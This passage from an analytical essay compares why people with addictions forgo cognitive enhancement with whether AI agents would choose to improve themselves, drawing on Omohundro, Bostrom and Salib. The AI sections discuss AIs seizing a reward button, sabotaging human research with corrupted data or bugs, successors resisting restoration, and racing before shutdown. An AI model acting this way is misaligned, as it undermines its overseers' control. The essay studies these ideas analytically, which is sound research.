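A more basic problem is that better reasoning about means wouldn't persuade an agent with only one goal to abandon it. If Dave wanted nothing but heroin, he would use his improved reasoning to get more heroin. Clearer thinking could make him quit if he also wanted something that heroin was damaging, such as his family's trust. Quitting would then serve goals he already had, so he would have no reason to refuse the enhancement. Enhancement could also make him quit by changing what he wanted, and only then would a heroin maximiser have a reason to refuse it.

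Training that makes people more patient is hard to classify. Becker and Murphy treat the discount rate as part of a person's preferences. On that view, someone who cares little about next year would lose by coming to care more, because they would give up pleasures they now think worth having. But many people with addictions already wish they gave more weight to the future, and the same training would help them carry out a plan they have been failing to follow.

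People may also avoid change because they value being an addict. Pickard argues that this identity is a source of value for some people, bringing a community and a way of life, and that quitting threatens it. Part of the evidence comes from an informal study by the psychologist Robert West, who asked long-term smokers in the week they quit whether they saw themselves as smokers or ex-smokers. They split evenly. Six months later, half of the self-described ex-smokers were still not smoking, while all the self-described smokers had started again.

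Those figures imply that a quarter of the whole group succeeded, which is not unusual, since roughly 75 percent relapse within a year. But people may call themselves ex-smokers because they can tell they are coping well. Pickard mentions larger studies that also link a non-addict identity to lasting abstinence, and calls the research preliminary.

None of this shows that anyone avoids enhancement to protect an addiction. A clinic could test this by offering the same free memory training under two descriptions, telling some drug users that it helps people remember things and others that it helps people recover from addiction. If more people refuse it under the second description, the time and effort involved wouldn't explain the difference, because the training is the same.

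### What happens when enhancement is on offer

Trials that offer training or medicine to people with addictions come closest to directly testing whether difficulty stops them from seeking enhancement. In 2011 Warren Bickel and colleagues studied 27 people in treatment for stimulant use, some of whom practised memory exercises such as repeating a string of digits backwards. According to the research digest NEJM Clinician, people in the memory group were paid for their own performance, while each person in the control group was paid whatever a partner in the memory group had earned. *Behavioral trainings and manipulations to reduce delay discounting* reports that the memory group came to discount the future less steeply than the control group.

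That would be a valuable change for someone whose main problem is impatience. However, the same review describes a later trial by Rass and colleagues in which almost the same training had no effect on discounting. According to *Cognitive Training Effectiveness on Memory, Executive Functioning, and Processing Speed*, the methadone patients in that trial improved on some memory tasks but not on ones unlike those they had practised. The two trials involved people with different addictions, which might explain the different results, but the earlier trial had only 27 people, so its result could also be luck.

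Other trials have had similarly narrow results. In *The impact of cognitive training in substance use disorder*, methamphetamine patients who engaged most with four weeks of memory training improved by 35 percent on the training task. Their questionnaire answers about impulsiveness and self-control also changed, but patients who have just spent a month working on self-control may well describe themselves differently. More encouragingly, a trial that combined cognitive training with work therapy reduced memory deficits in older veterans with alcohol problems.

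These results make low value a plausible alternative to difficulty as an explanation for why people with addictions do not seek cognitive training. If most of the training improves little besides performance on the exercises themselves, a person with an addiction could reasonably ignore it even if it were free and effortless.

It is harder to learn from the trials how many people want training. A typical programme runs several times a week for four to six weeks. *Predicting Relapse in Substance Use* describes 19 young people at a residential treatment centre in Norway who enrolled in a study of memory training. They attended 13.3 sessions on average, with a range of 1 to 24. Sessions were at least two days apart, so 13 sessions took more than three weeks, and many of these people were therefore willing to keep going for some time. But we can't work out how popular the training was without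 knowing how many residents turned it down. People who live in a treatment centre also have fewer other things to do, and their daily routine no longer revolves around finding drugs.

Some trials recruit only people who have already stopped. The participants in *Training and transfer effects of working memory training* were 50 patients at a Chinese rehabilitation centre who had not used heroin for at least five months. Such trials can show whether training works after an addiction, but not whether someone still devoted to heroin would want it.

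Taking a modafinil pill is much easier than training one's memory, though the drug does little for healthy adults' thinking. *Treatment of stimulant use disorder* describes a meta-analysis of 11 trials in people dependent on cocaine, in which those on modafinil were no more likely to stay in treatment than those on a placebo. If the people on modafinil noticed themselves thinking better and valued it, we might expect more of them to stay, though many presumably came for help with cocaine.

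Trial results are mixed on whether modafinil reduces cocaine use. *Psychostimulant Use Disorder, an Unmet Therapeutic Goal* describes two eight-week trials, with 62 and 94 patients, in which people on modafinil were more often abstinent. The meta-analysis also favoured modafinil, but the uncertainty ranges for its estimates just include no effect. In laboratory studies, modafinil made cocaine feel less good. Someone who wanted only cocaine would therefore have a reason to refuse modafinil even if it were easy to take.

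People who join these trials often want to cut down or stop, unlike the addict in the argument. The teenagers studied by Schuster and colleagues are a better match in this respect, because they used cannabis at least once a week and had no plans to quit. The researchers randomly assigned 64 of them to stop for four weeks and paid them up to $315 for passing urine tests. At least 48 managed it. Not all of the teenagers would have met the criteria for addiction, and the few who started again tended to have had more serious cannabis problems to begin with.

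A month without cannabis changed the teenagers' thinking very little. Compared with those who kept using it, those who stopped became about 11 milliseconds faster at cancelling a movement they had begun, a gain of 0.24 standard deviations. The researchers found no difference in memory or attention, and because they ran many tests, the one gain may be a fluke. Stopping for a month was feasible for most of these teenagers once they were paid, but it had little value as an enhancement.

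Across ten trials, Bolívar and colleagues found that payment also raised attendance at therapy by 0.43 standard deviations, when patients could earn at most about $11 a day. Some patients who would have missed a session were evidently close to attending. Difficulty could explain this, because the money offsets the trouble of going, but impatience could explain it equally well, because the money comes sooner than the benefits of therapy. *Use of a sequential multiple assignment randomized trial to test contingency management* cites a meta-analysis of 30 studies, which found that payments did more to promote abstinence from opioids when patients received them immediately.

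Researchers could separate the two explanations by varying when people get paid. *The effectiveness of abstinence‐based and harm reduction‐based interventions* describes a trial that randomly assigned homeless adults with alcohol dependence to three versions of a job-skills training programme. One group could attend paid training only if they abstained from alcohol, another could attend paid training whether or not they drank, and the third could attend on the same terms as the second but without pay. A similar trial could offer a short course in reasoning or planning to people who use drugs and don't intend to stop. Some would get no payment, some would get $10 after each session, and some would get $10 per session six months later. If the delayed payment raised attendance nearly as much as the immediate one, impatience would be an unlikely explanation. If only the immediate payment worked,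 the researchers would still need to check that people trusted them to pay later and didn't simply need the money that day. If hardly anyone came even for immediate pay, the researchers would next ask whether people saw any use for the course or feared what it might do to them.

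## Whether artificial agents would choose to improve themselves

Impatience, lack of time and competing goals could each explain why a person with an addiction doesn't seek enhancement. An artificial agent might have none of these obstacles, since it could have a single goal, care about next year as much as today and work on improving itself without losing wages. If even an agent like that had good reason not to enhance itself, enhancement would be worth pursuing much less often than Bostrom's claim suggests.

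### The argument that they would

The AI researcher Steve Omohundro argues in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that goal-seeking systems of any design will have a drive to improve themselves, meaning a tendency that will be present unless someone explicitly counteracts it. He reasoned in a 2007 talk that a goal-driven system takes whichever action best serves its goals. Most actions help once, but self-improvement helps the system in everything it does afterwards, so the benefit is extremely large.

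Omohundro also expects such a system to remove faults in its reasoning that people tolerate. For example, a system that preferred San Francisco to Palo Alto, Berkeley to San Francisco, and Palo Alto to Berkeley would waste fuel driving in circles. He says evolution fixes only the faults that are already causing trouble, but a self-improving system would consider every situation it might face.

Bostrom thinks an agent can safely leave a fault alone if nobody is likely to exploit it. Whether he is right about a particular agent depends largely on how much time or money the repair would take. If there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that a fault will lose an agent $10,000, fixing it is worth $10. A program that could fix it with a few cents of computation should do so, while a person who would need a week of study should not.

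Bostrom argues that enhancement would be enormously valuable to an agent that has fairly unbounded goals and is in a position to become the first superintelligence. Such an agent can always use more of what it wants, and enhancement might give it a decisive advantage over everyone else, letting it shape the future as it liked. This claim is much narrower than the claims about random desires that Gallow and Tarsney examined, because it specifies both the kind of goal and the situation.

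Suppose an agent wants as many paperclips as possible. It will make a million with its current abilities, but would make 10²⁰ if it became the first superintelligence. Even an attempt with a one in a billion chance of success would yield 10¹¹ paperclips on average, which is 100,000 times the million it would lose by giving up everything else. An agent that wants exactly 32 paperclips, and is already 99 percent sure of getting them, can raise its chances by at most one percentage point. Bostrom notes that it might still gather resources to check its count repeatedly, but only if it lost nothing important by doing so.

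### What improvement would cost a program

*Levels of Self-Improvement in AI* lists many ways programs could improve, including faster hardware, more hardware, new data, rewritten code and a larger number of AIs. Bostrom writes that advanced software agents might also download skills and swap memories.

A program's largest advantage is that it can copy its improvements. Suppose an attempt to make diagnoses ten percentage points more accurate costs 5,000 and has an even chance of working. A human mechanic with 400 repairs left would gain 2,000 on average, so the attempt isn't worthwhile. A program running as 100 copies, each with 400 repairs left, would gain 200,000 on average. One copy can also look for improvements while the other 99 keep working, so little work is lost. The evolutionary reason for distrusting simple enhancements also doesn't apply to programs.

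An agent that wants to improve itself may still have trouble finding an improvement. Omohundro pictured a system that had a detailed model of its own program and could reason about changes to it. The leading AI systems of 2026 are neural networks, whose abilities depend on billions of numbers that nobody fully understands. Making one much better usually means training it further or training a new one, which takes a lot of computing power. An AI that wanted to do this would first have to get the computing power from the people who control it.

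Improvements may also become harder to find. In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis*, Thorstad doubts that self-improvement would keep accelerating, partly because researchers tend to find the easy ideas first. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) asks what returns a mind would get from using its intelligence to become more intelligent. He argues that the evolution of the human brain shows no sign of steeply diminishing returns.

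Suppose an agent gains 10 units of value from its first round of self-improvement and gives up 3 units to carry out each round. If each gain is half the previous one, the agent should stop after two rounds. If each is 90 percent of the previous one, it should stop after twelve. If the gains never shrink, it should never stop. Diminishing returns therefore make a runaway process less likely, but they don't give an agent a reason to refuse the first round.

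### A successor that wants something else

In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, the law professor Peter Salib (2024) argues that most AIs able to improve themselves would have good reasons not to. An improved AI might not share the original's goals, and would be better at getting its own way. This concern would apply even to the first round of self-improvement, and Salib says his argument doesn't depend on self-improvement being difficult. He uses words such as "want" and "fear" as metaphors, and requires only that an AI act as if it had goals.

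Suppose an AI that makes paperclips is considering whether to build a more capable successor. It could copy its own programmed objective into the successor. But if that objective rewards each machine only for the paperclips it makes itself, the successor will be a stronger rival for the same steel. Salib expects objectives like this to be common, because an AI would learn very little from a reward it received whenever anyone in the world made a paperclip.

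The two machines could instead share one objective, so that they gained or lost together. This still might not work, because AIs can learn goals that differ from the ones their designers reward, which researchers call goal misgeneralisation. In one experiment, an AI earned reward for opening chests with keys, and during training there were always more chests than keys. In a later setting with twice as many keys as chests, it collected every key before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless. Similarly, natural selection favoured ancestors who left more descendants, but people came to value food and sex for their own sake, and learning about evolution hasn't changed that.

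The paperclip AI might likewise have learned to value bending metal. A successor trained on the same objective might discover that casting is more efficient and learn to value casting instead. It would make more paperclips, but it would use steel for a process the original didn't care about. To pass on its actual goals, the original would have to find them among its billions of numbers, and human researchers don't know how to do that either. Keeping a backup wouldn't solve the problem, since a successor with different goals would have a reason to stop anyone from restoring the old version.

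Some improvements are less risky for an AI than others. Salib accepts that faster hardware is relatively low-risk, but he thinks that a mind running at a very different speed might develop new priorities, and that people might notice an AI building a chip factory. Exact copies would have the same goals, but they would compete if each wanted only the metal that it bent itself. An AI could also use a search engine or a specialised program, as a person uses a calculator, without changing its goals. The argument is strongest for retraining and for new systems, which probably offer the largest gains.

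How much this risk should deter an agent depends on what it stands to gain. Let *s* be the chance that the successor shares the original's goals, *G* the gain if it does and *L* the loss if it doesn't. Building it is worthwhile if:

*s* × *G* − (1 − *s*) × *L* > *C*

Suppose an agent can achieve 100 by itself, 150 with a successor that shares its goals and nothing with one that doesn't. Then *G* is 50 and *L* is 100. Even if *C* is zero, the agent should build the successor only if *s* is above two thirds. But in the special case where Bostrom's argument is strongest, that of the unbounded paperclip maximiser, the agent has a million paperclips to lose and 10²⁰ to gain. It should go ahead if *s* is above one in 100 trillion, so Salib's argument is weakest here.

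That calculation assumes the maximiser must act now or never. If it can wait, it may do better by first learning how to pass on its goals. Suppose *s* is 50 percent today and would be 90 percent after a year of research. Waiting is better if the chance of losing the opportunity during that year is below about 44 percent. The AI might lose it because a rival builds a more capable system first, or because people shut the AI down. Salib himself points out that people are likely to stop running old models once they have better ones, which gives an AI a reason to hurry.

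### Why the order of arrival matters

Salib says that whether an AI would hold back from improving itself depends on three capabilities: improving itself, seeing the risk in doing so, and aligning a successor, which means making sure the successor shares its goals. These capabilities could arrive in six different orders.

| Order of arrival | What Salib expects the AI to do |
|---|---|
| Improve, see the risk, align | Improve for a while, then stop until it can align a successor |
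| Improve, align, see the risk | Improve without stopping |
| See the risk, improve, align | Hold back until it can align a successor |
| See the risk, align, improve | Hold back until it can do both |
| Align, see the risk, improve | Improve as soon as it can |
| Align, improve, see the risk | Improve as soon as it can |

Salib thinks the third order is by far the most likely, because easier problems usually get solved before harder ones. An AI can recognize the risk just by understanding that it has goals and that a more capable system might have different ones. To improve itself deliberately, it needs both that understanding and the ability to do advanced machine learning research. Aligning a successor is harder still, because there seem to be many more ways to build a capable AI than to build one that also has the right goals. Most people can follow the argument about risk, few can advance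 AI research, and nobody had solved alignment when Salib wrote.

He therefore predicts that progress will plateau for a while once AIs reach roughly human ability, "at least if AIs have their way". People would then have a chance to solve alignment first and give the existing AIs goals that suit humanity. If alignment instead turned out to be easier than improving AI, some of the dangerous orderings would become likely, but people would probably also solve alignment soon.

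The plateau could be short for the AIs that people would least like to see improved. An AI that wants only paperclips may find its goal easier to pass on than an AI that cares about human welfare, which is a more complex goal. If so, the first AI would improve itself while the second waited.

Competition could also push AIs to improve themselves even if each would prefer that none did. Salib thinks AIs might cooperate better than people do, because there may be few of them at first and they might be able to inspect each other's code. They might also sabotage human research by corrupting data or adding bugs. However, to trust another AI after reading its code, an AI would need much of the understanding that Salib says it would lack when trying to align its successor.

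### Whether a rational agent must keep its goals

Salib argues that an AI would avoid self-improvement to protect its goals. Omohundro also expects AIs to protect their goals, and compares them to a person deciding whether to try crack cocaine for the first time. The person can imagine being a blissful addict and still reject that life by their present standards.

Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, deny that instrumental rationality requires agents to preserve their goals. It requires them to take suitable means to the goals they have. An agent may pursue a goal perfectly well until it abandons that goal, and afterwards it has no reason to pursue it because the goal is no longer its own. The agent is therefore not instrumentally irrational at any point. Whether it had good reasons to change its goals is a question about choosing ends, which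 belongs to a different kind of rationality.

A commenter on the LessWrong post about *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* saw this as a debate over words. The commenter worries about agents that care about something the way Gandhi cared about avoiding murder. Gandhi would refuse a pill that would make him willing to kill because he would expect people to die if he took it, whether or not a theory of rationality required him to refuse. This reply seems right for predicting what an AI will do, because a system that chooses actions by their expected effect on paperclips will count a change of goal as a loss of paperclips.

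The timing argument is also weaker against Salib when the successor is a separate machine. An AI that builds a rival keeps its old goal but now has to compete for steel, so it has chosen a bad means to that goal.

### Ideal and imperfect agents that can change themselves

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, put Omohundro's argument about goals into mathematical form. Their agent can change how it will choose or what it will want at any step. They compare three versions:

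- The hedonistic agent judges the future by whatever goals it will have then. Its best plan is to give itself a goal that everything satisfies.
- The ignorant agent judges the future by its present goals but doesn't take into account that changing itself will change what it does. It is indifferent to such changes and may damage itself by accident.
- The realistic agent judges the future by its present goals and correctly predicts how a changed version of itself would act. It makes only harmless changes.

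One example is a chess program that finds a bug that lets it set its own score to the maximum forever. The hedonistic version would use the bug and stop trying to win at chess. The realistic version would not use it, because it would then win fewer games in the future.

The result for the realistic agent supports Omohundro's view that an agent will protect its goals, but it doesn't show that the agent would seek enhancement. This agent already always picks the best available action, so a change can't improve its choices. It might accept a change that saved computing time while leaving its behaviour the same. An agent that makes mistakes has more to gain from enhancement, but it can also be wrong about how to change itself.

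Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, studied agents of this kind. At each step the agent earns between 0 and 1, and it multiplies the value of a reward by *γ* for every step it has to wait. With *γ* = 0.99, the most it can expect from any point onwards is 1/(1 − *γ*), or 100. Suppose its choices at the start can fall short of the best by at most *ε*. If it can modify itself, the expected loss from step *t* onwards, as valued at that step, can be as large as:

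min(*ε* / *γ*ᵗ⁻¹, 1/(1 − *γ*))

If *ε* is 1, the agent starts within 1 percent of the best possible performance. The possible loss grows to about 2.7 points by step 101 and about 10 by step 231. By step 460 it can reach all 100 points, because a loss of that size at that step is discounted to slightly less than 1 point at the start. An agent that can make errors of this size might therefore accept a change that will ruin it later. More impatient agents can deteriorate faster. With *γ* = 0.9 and the same 1 percent error, the loss can be total by about step 45.

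Mistaken beliefs or goals don't have this effect if the agent optimises perfectly. For example, if the agent misjudges the value of each step by at most 0.01 and *γ* is 0.99, it can lose at most 2 of the 100 points, however long it runs. It might still be wrong about what is valuable, but it won't change itself in ways that it considers worse.

These are worst cases, and Tětek and colleagues don't predict that real systems will do this badly. They assume that the agent can make any change at any time and that nobody corrects it. But the result gives imperfect agents a reason for caution that doesn't depend on a rival successor. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has a similar worry about AI systems that build their successors. According to The Decoder, it warns that rare misalignments could compound until people lose control of the systems. Knowing about the danger might not protect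 an agent, because its reasoning about its own errors could also be wrong.

### Why reward may not work like a drug

The hedonistic agent resembles a person with an addiction. *Reward button alignment* makes this comparison for an AI with brain-like learning that receives reward when a person presses a button. After a few presses, the AI would want more, just as someone who has tried an addictive drug may want it again. People could then get useful work out of the AI by promising to press the button, until it found a way to seize the button.

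One reader objected that the comparison makes such an AI look less dangerous than it would be. Drugs tend to impair people's thinking, which limits the harm someone with an addiction can do. But if people design the reward well, an AI that earns more of it also becomes more capable.

An AI would plausibly improve while it has to earn its reward. In training, reward strengthens whatever the AI did to get it, so an AI rewarded for good code will tend to write better code without having to choose enhancement. But if the AI seized the button that delivers its reward and pressed it constantly, it would receive as much for doing nothing as for solving a hard problem, and it would no longer learn anything useful from reward. It might still want more intelligence to stop people from taking the button back.

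Another reader pointed out that people with addictions often want to stop wanting the drug. *Reward button alignment* assumes that designers would first remove the AI's other motives, so none would compete with its desire for the button to be pressed. Such an AI would be much closer to a single-minded addict than most people with addictions are.

The designers could also make enhancement less attractive. The same post quotes a proposal by Bostrom to reward an AI with tokens, where the first gives it 99 percent of its maximum possible utility and the second gives it 99 percent of what remains. Bostrom meant to discourage long-term plans against the AI's owners, but the scheme would also discourage self-improvement. If the AI expected its first token tomorrow, an improvement that took a month could add at most 1 percent of that maximum.

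### What AI systems have done so far

By late 2026, AI systems were doing a substantial share of the work of improving AI. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) describes a test in which models reproduce the results of published papers using the papers' code and data. Models succeeded about 20 percent of the time in 2024 and had nearly mastered the test fifteen months later. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports an experiment on a less mechanical skill, choosing the next step at difficult points in real research. Claude matched the human researcher's judgement 51 percent of the time in November 2025 and 64 percent in April 2026.

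It is harder to say how much this speeds up research as a whole. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–24. Kwa (2026), of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, calculated that coding agents alone must have more than doubled the output of Anthropic's researchers. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with the calculation, which assumes that the new code is as good as the old and no wordier. In August, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), Anthropic said that AI had made its research significantly faster, but that it didn't yet believe the speed had doubled.

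Anthropic's own estimates warrant some caution. METR (2026) reviewed the company's February risk report and found that the report didn't adequately support its conclusion about automated research. The report relied on a survey that provided little evidence, partly because of its sample size and the framing of its questions.

METR also tracks the length of the tasks that AI systems can reliably complete alone. According to The Next Web, this length has been doubling roughly every four months, whereas it previously doubled every seven months. The trend shows that progress has sped up, but not how much of the speed-up came from AI helping with the research.

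People assigned that research to the AI systems. In the terms used for human enhancement, *p* has risen and *C* has fallen, because AI systems can now do research that recently needed skilled people. But doing assigned research doesn't show that Claude wants to become more capable, since the same systems also write software for banks when asked.

Researchers could look for a motive by giving an AI agent a long series of ordinary tasks and leaving an upgrade available without mentioning it. Suppose the upgrade uses 50 minutes of the agent's computing budget and then saves one minute per task. An agent that values enhancement as a means should take it with 100 tasks left but not with 20. If the agent doesn't take it with 100 left, the researchers could reduce the computing time it requires or point out the benefit, as in the tests for people. They could also offer either a larger memory or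 retraining that is equally useful and requires the same computing time. An agent that accepts the memory but refuses the retraining may be protecting its goals.

They would also have to tell the agent that it was free to use the upgrade. Otherwise, a model trained to stay within its instructions might refuse the upgrade only because it had not been given permission.

Events so far fit the first part of the order Salib considers most likely. He reports that GPT-4, a model from 2023, could already explain the risk that one AI poses to another, and AI systems became useful for AI research later. But the plateau hasn't followed, and progress has sped up. Salib's prediction could still be right, because it is about what would happen if AIs got to choose, and people are still deciding what to build. However, Anthropic's statement that AI has made its research significantly faster counts against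 his further suggestion that capable AIs might hold back human research. One possible reason AIs help with this research is that a model can explain the risk to a user without having any lasting goals of its own that a successor would threaten.
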